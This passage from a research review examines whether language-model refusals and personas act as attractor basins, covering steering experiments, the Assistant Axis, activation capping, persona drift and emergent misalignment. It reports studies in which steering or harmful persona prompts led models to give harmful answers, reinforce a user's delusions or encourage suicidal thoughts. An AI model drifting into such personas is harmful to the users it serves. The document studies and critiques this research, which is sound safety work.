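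In reasoning models, both the reasoning text and the activations affect whether the model refuses or complies. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that existing reasoning text partly counteracted steering, unless the model could rewrite that text while being steered. Reasoning written under steering also influenced the final answer after the steering had stopped.

If refusal persists only because the model conditions on the words it has already written, it may still be a metastable state of the token process, but it would not need a basin in activation space. To isolate any effect of the key-value cache, an experimenter could steer only one of two runs with identical text, then measure how large a later push each run needs to switch between refusal and compliance.

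## Steering a model while it writes: recovery and commitment

A model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses, so a longer explanation gives more time than a refusal to watch the model recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered them towards an unrelated topic throughout the answer. Occasionally a model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question.

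### Restarts under a continuing push

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders. For each direction, the researchers looked for the strength at which a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced repetitive nonsense. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again. It scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic.

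Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all responses. Four smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and three from the Gemma 2 family, each recovered in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. With only five models, the researchers could not tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap.

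In one recovery, Llama was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards "body positions". It began with standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75, despite a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

The steering stayed on at every token, including those after the restart. This is therefore resistance to a continuing push, and it does not show what a model does once a push ends. A simple attractor doesn't behave this way either. Suppose the strong tanh rule receives a constant push of −0.4:

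x(t+1) = tanh(2·x(t) − 0.4)

A state that starts near 0.96 moves only to about 0.87, so it stays in the same attractor despite the push. But a state that is already negative settles near −0.98 and stays there for as long as the push lasts. Llama went off topic and then came back under the same push, which this rule cannot reproduce. Random sampling might have moved Llama out of a metastable state, or the off-topic text might have triggered a correction as it accumulated.

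Some internal features contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. Disabling all 26 lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%, while disabling random features with similar activity did not lower it. However, about half of the 26 were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they are not all detectors of off-topic text.

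### How much of the recovery the text explains

To test whether off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, the researchers gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the steering seems to hinder recovery.

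Most of these responses contained no explicit restart, even after the steering stopped. Some may have drifted back to the question without one, which the scoring would have missed. The researchers tried using an automatic judge to detect these silent recoveries but abandoned it, because responses it rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 when a human rated them.

A second control concerned what happens after the restart. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared three kinds of text, all written under steering:

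| What came before the text | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage that the model had written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the text after the natural restart. Recent on-topic text explains about 47% of the sustained recovery, (30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7). McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

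The unexplained share is probably less than half. A restart counted as a recovery only if it improved the answer, so the natural continuations were selected for success, while those after the supplied passage were not. A fairer test would run the whole transcript, up to and including the restart, through the model without steering to rebuild the cache, and then switch the steering back on. If new continuations stayed on topic as often as those from the original cache, the text would explain the whole recovery.

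The prompt also affects how often a model restarts and recovers. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after any drift raised Llama's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. In another experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise.

### Correct and wrong answers as two basins

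*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) makes a bolder claim about attractors. It argues that correct answers and hallucinations (false statements that models make with apparent confidence) lie in two different basins, and that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and with Yangon 17 times. Because the prompt was identical each time, the difference came from random sampling. For 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions in correct and hallucinated completions diverged as soon as it had processed the first token it generated.

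In the main experiment, Akarlar replaced the newest token's activation at one layer and one step of a correct run with the one from a hallucinated run, or the reverse, and let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Inserting the hallucinated run's activation turned a correct answer into a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer and 68.5% on average across all layers. The reverse swap corrected a hallucination in only 33.3% of trials at its most effective layer and 16.0% on average.

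A simpler account is that early tokens determine later ones and wrong answers are more common on these prompts. If a swap only made the model choose its answer again, and the model named the wrong city 85% of the time, the swap would spoil 85% of the correct answers and repair 15% of the wrong ones. This large asymmetry would arise even without basins.

Akarlar's comparison does not rule this out. The paper compares the corruption rate with a baseline of 10.4%, which is how often the model answered correctly without a swap. The right baseline is how often the model hallucinated without a swap, which could be anything up to about 90%.

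One set of the experiment's tests, at layer 20, varied the step at which the swap was made. It included step 0, before the model has written anything, and this works as an accidental control. Correct and hallucinated runs have identical activations at that point, so the swap changes nothing. The corruption rate was still between 58% and 67% at every step, including step 0, which suggests that most of the apparent corruption would have happened without the swap.

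The peak figures are also unreliable because each is the best result from 28 layers. If every layer had the average rate, the best of 28 would still reach 87.5% for corruption in more than half of such experiments, and the same is true of the 33.3% peak for repair. Akarlar also reports that repair rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the swap lasted four steps instead of one, and interprets this as a sign of a deep basin. But one-step repair at layer 20 was 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% in three parts of the study. With 24 trials each, the rise could easily be noise.

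Activations from the matching prompt repaired more answers than resampling did (p = 0.025), but their advantage over activations from unrelated prompts was borderline (p = 0.056). These controls matter because almost any disturbance repairs some answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), which transplanted activations to rescue failed reasoning, a random vector of the same length still succeeded 20.7% of the time.

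Akarlar's best evidence for a restoring force is a preliminary test. Removing a direction associated with hallucination from the activations did not prevent hallucinations, because the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. This looks like a return, but if the wrong words were already in the text, the model could have recomputed the signal from them. So far, the results can be explained without two basins, although a larger study with the right baseline might still find them.

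### How nearby runs separate

Akarlar's runs parted because the sampler chose different tokens. Jaca and colleagues, whose greedy runs differed only by a slight change to the embedded prompt, measured the distance between them as

d(t) = 1 − cos(h(t), h′(t))

where h and h′ are the final-layer activations of the two runs at token t, and smoothed it over 16 tokens. In a chaotic system, nearby paths should separate roughly as

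d(t) ≈ d₀·e^(λt)

with a positive λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. A negative λ means that they are converging.

The runs did not follow this curve. About 90% of pairs showed the pattern described earlier, in which λ was typically negative until one token differed, and then the distance jumped. The fits were too poor to give a reliable λ, so the researchers also counted the tokens before the first difference. They still interpret the pattern as a sign of chaos, in which a small disturbance stays hidden until it changes the choice of one token.

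Their most useful experiment limited how far back the model could attend. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, because the disturbance could not spread. They separated almost at once with very small windows, never with intermediate ones, and late with large ones. Jaca and colleagues attribute the intermediate result to the altered prompt sliding out of view before any token had changed. The tokens written before then still had slightly different activations in the two runs, but this difference was evidently too small to change a later token.

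A model's persona could be stable even if its wording is chaotic. A chaotic system can have an attractor, where nearby paths move apart but stay within the same region. Similarly, two replies can differ in every sentence and both come from a helpful assistant. A test for a persona attractor therefore has to track a persona score rather than the distance between activations, which will jump whenever the wording changes.

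### Holding the text fixed

In all these studies, as in experiments with brief steering, the model was free to write different words after the disturbance. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models for only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response. Brief steering at the start could even change how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carried the effect.

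The difficulty is that the text is part of the loop. In Pakniyat's terms, each step of generation has the form

new cache = F(old cache, token)

When a model is writing, it chooses each token using the cache from earlier tokens. A disturbance to the cache can therefore change a token, which then influences everything after it. Supplying the tokens from outside prevents the disturbance from changing them. Pakniyat also proves that new tokens never alter the cache entries for earlier ones, so a disturbed entry stays disturbed and any recovery has to appear in the activations of new tokens.

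A fuller version of the cache test proposed earlier would go as follows.

1. Take a fixed text and run it through the model without steering, recording the persona score at each token.
2. Run the same text again, steer for the first 20 tokens, and stop.
3. Compare the persona scores and the next-token probabilities of the two runs at every later token.
4. At several points, let copies of both runs write freely, to see whether any remaining difference affects behaviour.

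The text should suit both personas equally well, as a table of rainfall figures would, because a passage in the assistant's usual voice would itself pull the model back towards the assistant. The experiment needs the usual random control and a range of steering strengths, since researchers disagree widely about what counts as moderate. Jones used steering vectors at most about 13% as long as a typical activation, whereas other studies add vectors as long as the activation itself.

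If the difference between the runs lasts, the cache is holding the persona without help from the text. If it fades, the explanation might still not be an attractor, because both runs are reading the same words, and because attention dilutes old disturbances. Suppose each new token attends equally to everything before it and takes on a fraction g of the average deviation it finds there. The deviation at token t then shrinks in proportion to

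t^(g − 1)

With g = 0.5, the disturbance halves between token 20 and token 80 and falls to a tenth of its token-20 size by token 2,000. Each halving takes four times as much text as the last. Near an attractor like those of the tanh rule, a disturbance instead loses a fixed share of its size at every step, so each halving takes the same number of steps. Real attention is not uniform, but the shape of the decay would still help distinguish these two cases.

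*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports a similar experiment with steering against self-doubt. Vitenko added a direction at the paragraph breaks of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning, which made the model less likely to begin the next paragraph with a word like "Wait". This shortened its output on a test of school maths problems by 45.8%. To see whether the altered cache mattered, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens, through the model once with steering and once without. For tokens straight after a steered break, the median change in probability was 793-fold. For all other tokens, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

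With the text held fixed, the internal trace of each push had almost no effect beyond the next token, so most of the lasting change must have come from the words that the push produced. This is strong evidence, in one small model, that the effects of steering persist mainly through the text. However, only about 1% of tokens were steered, and steering twenty tokens in a row might leave a stronger internal trace.

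The cache can hold a decision that the text does not show. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an edit that changed a model's answer from 17 to 15, both of which start with the same digit. The experimenters held that digit fixed and swapped cached vectors between the edited and unedited runs. Restoring any of three partial sets of the original vectors brought back 17, but none of the three edited sets produced 15 on its own. The hidden state therefore influenced the second digit. As in Akarlar's swaps, one answer was much easier to produce than the other.

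Hidden information can also last longer than one token. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), some models recovered a code from an earlier prompt after the cache entries for the code were gone, because later entries had carried the information forward. A persona might in principle survive this way after the text that established it is out of reach, though carrying a code forward does not imply correcting errors in it.

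*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a way to measure how much of the effect of several turns of steering persists through the text and how much through the hidden state. The researchers steer a model while it writes about one option but not while it writes about another, then switch the steering off and ask it to choose. They repeat the choice with a cache rebuilt from the same words without steering. Any preference that remains comes from the text, and the difference in preference between the two caches is the hidden state's contribution. Measuring a persona score instead of the preference would test whether the hidden state carries a persona forward beyond what the text does.

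## Where personas lie in activation space and how they drift

Researchers often track a persona over time by measuring activations along a direction called a persona vector. This vector is the model's average activation when prompted to show a trait minus its average activation when prompted to suppress it. Beckmann and Butlin describe seven that other researchers extracted from two small open models, including those for evil, sycophancy and humour. Steering along one of them changes the model's answers on many unrelated subjects.

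A change of persona can also change what other directions represent. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of a direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. In the default assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, it becomes strongly active for the phishing email, so a model's preferences may be only as stable as its persona.

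### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play, to locate the default assistant among them. A vector for one trait doesn't show that location. The researchers used 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", with five system prompts for each. In every role, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers discarded answers that did not express the role and averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave each role one point in activation space, or two if the model played it fully in some answers and only partly in others.

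Roles differ mainly along a small number of directions. Four account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In ordinary chat responses, these directions explain only 19% to 34% of the total variation, and the rest probably concerns content and syntax.

The direction of greatest variation is nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lies almost at the edge of the second group. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

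v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation over all fully played roles)

Steering along this axis changes which character the model adopts. When a system prompt cast Qwen as a debugger and someone asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious role.

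The axis seems to partly predate assistant training, since in base models it already promotes helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. The map doesn't show how personas change over time, because a system prompt fixed each role while the researchers measured it.

### Drift, and what the latest message predicts

To see how the position changes, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The model under study had no system prompt. It drifted only slightly from its default position in coding and writing conversations, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

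The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the next response will lie. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a linear regression. The message explained 53–77% of the variation in the response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response.

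This argues against one simple account of drift, in which every message gives the persona a push and the pushes add up. If y(t) is the position after message t and m(t) is the message's effect, that account says

y(t) = y(t−1) + m(t)

The latest message should then predict the change well and the position badly. After ten unrelated messages of similar strength, it would explain all of the change but only a tenth of the variation in position. The regression found the reverse, which fits better with each message setting the position afresh:

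y(t) = m(t) + noise

The persona's stability depends on the input. A coding conversation keeps the model near the assistant persona because each message asks for code, and a therapy conversation moves it away because the messages become more emotional.

The low figure for change adds less support than it seems to. If each message sets the position and successive messages are unrelated, the message should explain half as much of the change as of the position, or about 27–38%. Real messages resemble the ones before them. If c is the correlation between the effects of successive messages, the expected figure is

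R²(change) = R²·(1 − c)² / (2·(1 − R²·c))

With an R² of 0.65 for position and a c of 0.55, this gives 0.10. The observed value therefore matches the input-driven account's prediction for conversations that stay on one subject.

But the same numbers could come from a model whose persona persists by itself, because the simulated user was responding to the model's replies. Suppose the model had settled into an intimate, confiding character, and the user answered in kind. The user's message would then predict the model's position well, because it reflected where the model already was, but would predict the change in position badly, because there was little change to predict.

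| What determines the position | Prediction of position from the latest message | Prediction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Each message sets it afresh | Good | Poor if successive messages are similar |
| Each message adds a lasting push | Poor | Good |
| It persists inside the model, and the user responds to it | Good | Poor |
| Observed by Lu and colleagues | R² 0.53–0.77 | R² 0.10 |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. The regression also combined messages from all four domains, which differ in their average positions. An embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from one about grief, so part of the high R² may only reflect the subject of the conversation. An experimenter could separate these explanations by sending the same message after different histories, or by including the previous position in the regression.

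In another experiment, the same team tested whether an earlier turn affects a later one. Qwen first answered an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The position of the first answer thus accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers.

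This shows that the position helps predict later behaviour, which a difference in style alone might not, but it doesn't show that the position persists. The role instruction was still in the context during the second turn and could have caused both the first answer's distance from the assistant and the second answer's harmfulness. The content of the role also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both lie at a similar distance from the assistant.

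In one case study, Lu and colleagues describe a return to the default position as evidence of "an Assistant attractor". A prompt told Qwen to act as an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its position moved far from the assistant. Later, the user asked for explanations and practical advice, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The position returned to the normal range even though the original instruction was still in the context, and Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. But requests for explanations also keep the model near the assistant in other conversations, so the messages themselves may have caused the return. Neutral messages would have been a better test for an attractor.

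### The same question after different histories

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, came closer to separating the effect of the conversation history from that of the latest message. They copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points, the last of them thousands of steps in, and added a fixed question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler, but choose Python after the coding session. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were.

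The latest message therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and coding conversations are less reliably stable than the results from 15-turn conversations suggest. However, the scale measures how the model speaks, not its position in activation space. The model still gave almost fully assistant-like answers to questions about its identity. The size of the effect also depends on which model scores it. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, scores from five judge models differed on whether the average change was positive or negative.

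In the larger study, the shift was already present at the first point measured and declined slightly afterwards. A session on an unrelated task had a similar effect, as did a real session in shuffled order. When software summarised the conversation to save space, the shift neither disappeared nor grew, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 summaries. These results suggest that the shift depended on the kind of context the models had, rather than building up over the session.

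Drift that stops growing might also seem to imply a restoring force. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model diverges from a reference model at each turn and found that the divergence fluctuates around a bounded level. It proposes the rule

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where D is the divergence, g is a systematic tendency that may pull large divergences back, η is noise and δ is the effect of reminders. The rule describes the data, but an attractor is not the only thing that would produce a plateau. Suppose that D(t) is just a constant plus fresh noise at every turn. A high value will usually precede a lower one, and on average the whole deviation disappears in one step. A fit to such data would find a very strong pull back to the constant, although nothing carries over from one turn to the next.

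### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by adding a restoring force of their own, which they call activation capping. At each token, they change the activation h to

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is a threshold. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 6, the minimum is −4, and the formula adds 4v, which brings the position up to 10. The method leaves all other directions alone.

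The researchers applied capping to eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the models harmful personas, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same prompts and tests, so the reduction may be slightly overstated. In replays of conversations where the models had drifted, capping also stopped Qwen from reinforcing a user's delusions and Llama from encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

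Capping is good evidence that the position along the axis affects behaviour, but not that the model would restore the position by itself, because the capping formula restores it at every token while it runs. If the model had a strong restoring force of its own, capping would seldom change the activations. A more informative experiment would cap the activations for several turns, stop, and track the position afterwards.

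Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments in this direction, both using Qwen and a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. They call the resulting character "Aura", a name the philosopher David Chalmers proposed. In the first experiment, they capped the activations only while the model was writing and recorded their position along the axis while it read the user's messages. That position was almost the same as in an uncapped run. The model doesn't seem to hold its own persona along this axis while it reads, and may use the axis to represent the user instead.

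Something must then bring the persona back when the model starts to write. In the second experiment, the researchers had the model process an Aura conversation, then edited the cached keys and values for its own past replies, shifting them towards the assistant at 16 layers without changing the text. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time. On 12 further questions, its average Aura score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

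Vitenko's steering left almost no trace in the cache, but it covered only about 1% of tokens, whereas Beckmann and Butlin edited every token of the model's replies. Their result shows that earlier replies sustain the persona partly through cached activations. It would be useful to know whether Aura returns after several more turns, since the text of the earlier replies is still Aura's.

### The case for persona basins

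Beckmann and Butlin count a region of persona space as a basin of attraction only if it is "privileged", meaning that the model tends to converge on it, and "sticky", meaning that the model resists leaving it. They also require basins to be discrete, with natural boundaries. They propose the assistant, the evil persona and Aura as candidates.

They are most confident that the assistant persona is an attractor. They consider it privileged because training is meant to concentrate the model's behaviour there, and sticky because it takes pressure from the conversation to move the model away. Both points are reasonable, but a persona that depended entirely on its input would also stay put until the input changed. This kind of stickiness is weaker than the usual definition of an attractor, which requires the system to return once the pressure stops.

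The evidence for the evil persona comes mainly from fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, often become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Different training sets shift the activations in similar directions. This may show that training favours the evil persona as it changes the weights, but it doesn't show that a conversation tends to converge on that persona.

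As evidence that personas are sticky, Beckmann and Butlin cite a result they describe as difficulty steering a model back after it has entered the evil region during a conversation. But the reversal experiments in the paper they cite, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used fine-tuned models. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical facts about Hitler until it adopted his identity, then filled the context with answers typical of an AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. Longer training made the persona harder to reverse because it changed the weights. In the earlier tanh example, this corresponds to a larger permanent input, which does not require a second basin.

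The same post does show that facts in the context can induce the persona without any training. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers the model gave as Hitler rose steeply at around six facts. Either an attractor or a direction with a threshold would produce such a rise. The facts also stayed in the context throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the persona would persist without them.

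A second study, *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured how deeply models adopt a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite it as evidence that a deeply induced persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, pulls the model into the evil basin. The study tested only behaviour, not activations. Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how firmly the model claims to be the persona and how far its answers shift towards harm.

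| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity | Shift towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that depends on a trigger tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name alone | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also says to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

With the name alone, the model firmly claimed to be Voldemort but gave far fewer harmful answers than when the prompt also told it to stay in character. If the model were either in the assistant basin or in the evil one, the shift towards harm should fall into two groups, but it takes intermediate values. This is weak evidence against basins, because averages over many questions could hide two groups. The results are not evidence for basins either, because Berczi and colleagues never removed the prompt or the examples to see whether the Voldemort persona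 remained.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Under the longer system prompt, Llama scored 0.96 for identity and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35, so any basin boundary would have to lie in a very different place in each model.

Emergent misalignment may also not lead to a single evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil through instructions or examples. In the fine-tuned models, the question affected how evil the answer was in a consistent way, while the prompted models showed no such pattern. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character left its internal direction for truth almost unchanged (cosine similarity of about 0.97), while emergent misalignment rotated it considerably (0.58). This supports Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between shallow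 roles and deeper personas. But depth here means how much of the model changes, and a model won't necessarily return to a deep persona after being pushed away from it.

### When assigned personas fade

Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona. The metaphor suggests a weak pull towards this default, and the best evidence for such a pull is that models lose other characters over time.

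In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds with them. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers tested how well the model still played its part.

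The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faded more when the user asked for ordinary help. The models' scores on a personality test moved away from the character's scores and towards those of the same models without personas. The models with personas at first answered more harmful requests than those without, but this difference shrank.

This resembles convergence from different starting points, which is one of the tests for an attractor. But all the models received the same user messages, and identical input makes any two runs more alike. The result is also evidence against the idea that any persona sustains itself through the text it produces, because the character faded even though the context contained the system prompt and dozens of earlier replies in character.

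One possible cause is that the system prompt loses influence as the context grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this hypothesis, called attention decay, in which the growing conversation gradually outweighs the original instruction. The tanh example shows what would follow. Let the default persona contribute a permanent input of 1, and let the system prompt oppose it with strength s:

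x(t+1) = tanh(0.5·x(t) + 1 − s)

When s is 2, the state settles near −0.90, the assigned persona. As s falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the state settles near −0.69, 0 and 0.69, and when s reaches 0 it returns to the default of 0.90. There is only one attractor at any time, and it moves as the prompt weakens. If the weight were 2 instead of 0.5, the state would stay negative until s fell to about 0.47, then jump to a positive value. The average scores that Luz de Araujo and colleagues report decline gradually, which fits a weight of 0.5, but averaging over many characters and models would smooth out sudden jumps, so scores from single dialogues would be more informative.

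A persona can also disappear suddenly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* repeated the incident with the agent Paul under controlled conditions. The agent received automated messages asking it to check for anything that needed attention, then a greeting from a person. When the system prompt described Paul at every turn, none of the 20 sessions failed. When the prompt described him only at the start, 37 of 40 sessions failed, for example because the agent treated Paul as somebody else. One automated message was enough to cause failures, and adding more did not increase the failure rate.

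Earlier conversation could temporarily substitute for the prompt. In 20 sessions where a person had chatted with Paul before the description disappeared, the agent never treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the description partway through a conversation brought Paul back in all five attempts. The switch was immediate in both directions, without the delay that two competing basins could cause.

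After the user objected, some agents went back to chatting normally, but only one of 18 answered primarily as Paul when asked who was speaking. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered primarily as Paul. A test that looked only for normal conversation would have wrongly counted the return to normal chat as a recovery.

The agents usually reverted to Claude, the underlying model's own identity. This may reflect a default in the weights, but the software still supplied a system prompt of about 27,000 characters that did not mention Paul, which could also have led them back to Claude. Running the agents with an almost empty context would distinguish between these explanations.

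### Clusters without dynamics

Some researchers have looked for persona attractors in how activations are arranged, without tracking how the activations change over time. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) compared a document of about 600 words that defines an AI agent's identity with seven paraphrases of it and seven documents in the same format that described other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B once and averaged the activations over all the document's tokens.

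The paraphrases formed a tight group. At layer 24, the average distance between two paraphrases was 0.007, compared with 0.022 between a paraphrase and a document about another agent (0 means that two activations point the same way). Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, and the separation largely remained when the other documents used the same commands as the original.

Averaging over a whole document makes this kind of result likely. Paraphrases share their subject matter, so their tokens cover a similar mix of topics. Averaging over 1,500 tokens also removes most of the variation from individual words, so even a small difference in subject is clearly visible.

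The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used only the activation at the last token. At layer 8, the distances were 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between groups. The model begins its reply from the last token, so a state that pulled it towards one identity should be visible there. Vasilenko argues that the last token mainly encodes what comes next. That is plausible, and the model can still read the identity from earlier tokens through attention. A fairer test would end every document with the same start-of-reply marker, so that differences in the final word could not hide a shared state.

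A five-sentence summary of the identity document lay 0.069 from the centre of the group at layer 24, about three times the typical distance of a full document about a different agent. The length and format of the text seem to have mattered more than whose identity it described, whereas an attractor for the identity should have drawn the summary closer to the centre.

Despite the paper's title, Vasilenko correctly says the evidence supports a geometric claim (where activations lie) and not a dynamical one (how they move). The model never wrote a reply, and nobody disturbed its activations, so the experiment could not have detected them returning to their earlier position.

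More detailed maps have the same limitation. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three small models and found that they lie near a curved surface with roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. Distances along the surface predicted which personas behave alike somewhat better than straight-line distances did (68.2% against 62.1% of comparisons correct in Llama). Professional roles such as teachers and doctors formed dense clusters, and fictional characters were more isolated. Because a system prompt put each persona in its position, the dense clusters do not by themselves show that the model has attractor basins. The curvature may help researchers choose better directions for steering, and it could improve the persona score in experiments that disturb a model and then check whether it recovers.

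## Whether behaviour carries over from turn to turn

Researchers can look for persistence without measuring activations by recording whether a model behaves the same way from one turn to the next. For example, behaviour carries over if refusing one request makes the model more likely to refuse the next. Carry-over is a weaker property than an attractor, because earlier behaviour can influence a model even if the model would not return to that behaviour after a disturbance.

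### Conversations as two-state chains

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) carry over from turn to turn. They drew questions from six datasets and ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each dataset on each of three open models. A program labelled every answer, for example detecting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

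One study modelled each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, one for turns that show the behaviour and one for turns that don't. Each state has a staying probability, which is the chance that the next turn is in the same state. The sum of the two staying probabilities, called the trace, measures persistence. If a model refuses with probability p at every turn regardless of what it did before, the staying probabilities are p and 1 − p, so the trace is 1. A model that never switched would have a trace of 2. The average trace was about 1.6 for refusal, about 1.1 for hallucination, and 1.31 across all six datasets.

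The refusal figures show how long this kind of persistence lasts. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, a refusal followed 90% of refusals and an answer followed 67% of answers. The chance of a refusal was therefore 90% after a refusal and 33% after an answer, a gap of 57 percentage points. In a Markov chain, the gap shrinks by the same factor at every turn. This factor is the second eigenvalue of the chain:

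λ = 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57

After five turns, the gap is 0.57⁵, or about 6 percentage points. At that point, the chance of a refusal is 78% in a conversation that began with a refusal and 72% in one that began with an answer. Both figures approach the same long-run value, 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%.

The two states would be permanent only if the transition matrix had a trace of 2. With these numbers, a run of refusals lasts ten turns on average and a run of answers three, so the states are at most briefly metastable. The real decay may be somewhat slower, since a simple chain leaves out the small separate effect that Simhi and colleagues found for behaviour two and three turns back.

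### Similar questions in a row

These numbers don't yet establish that one answer influences the next, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. They started each sequence with a random question and repeatedly added the most similar one left. Even a model with no memory of earlier turns would tend to treat similar questions alike.

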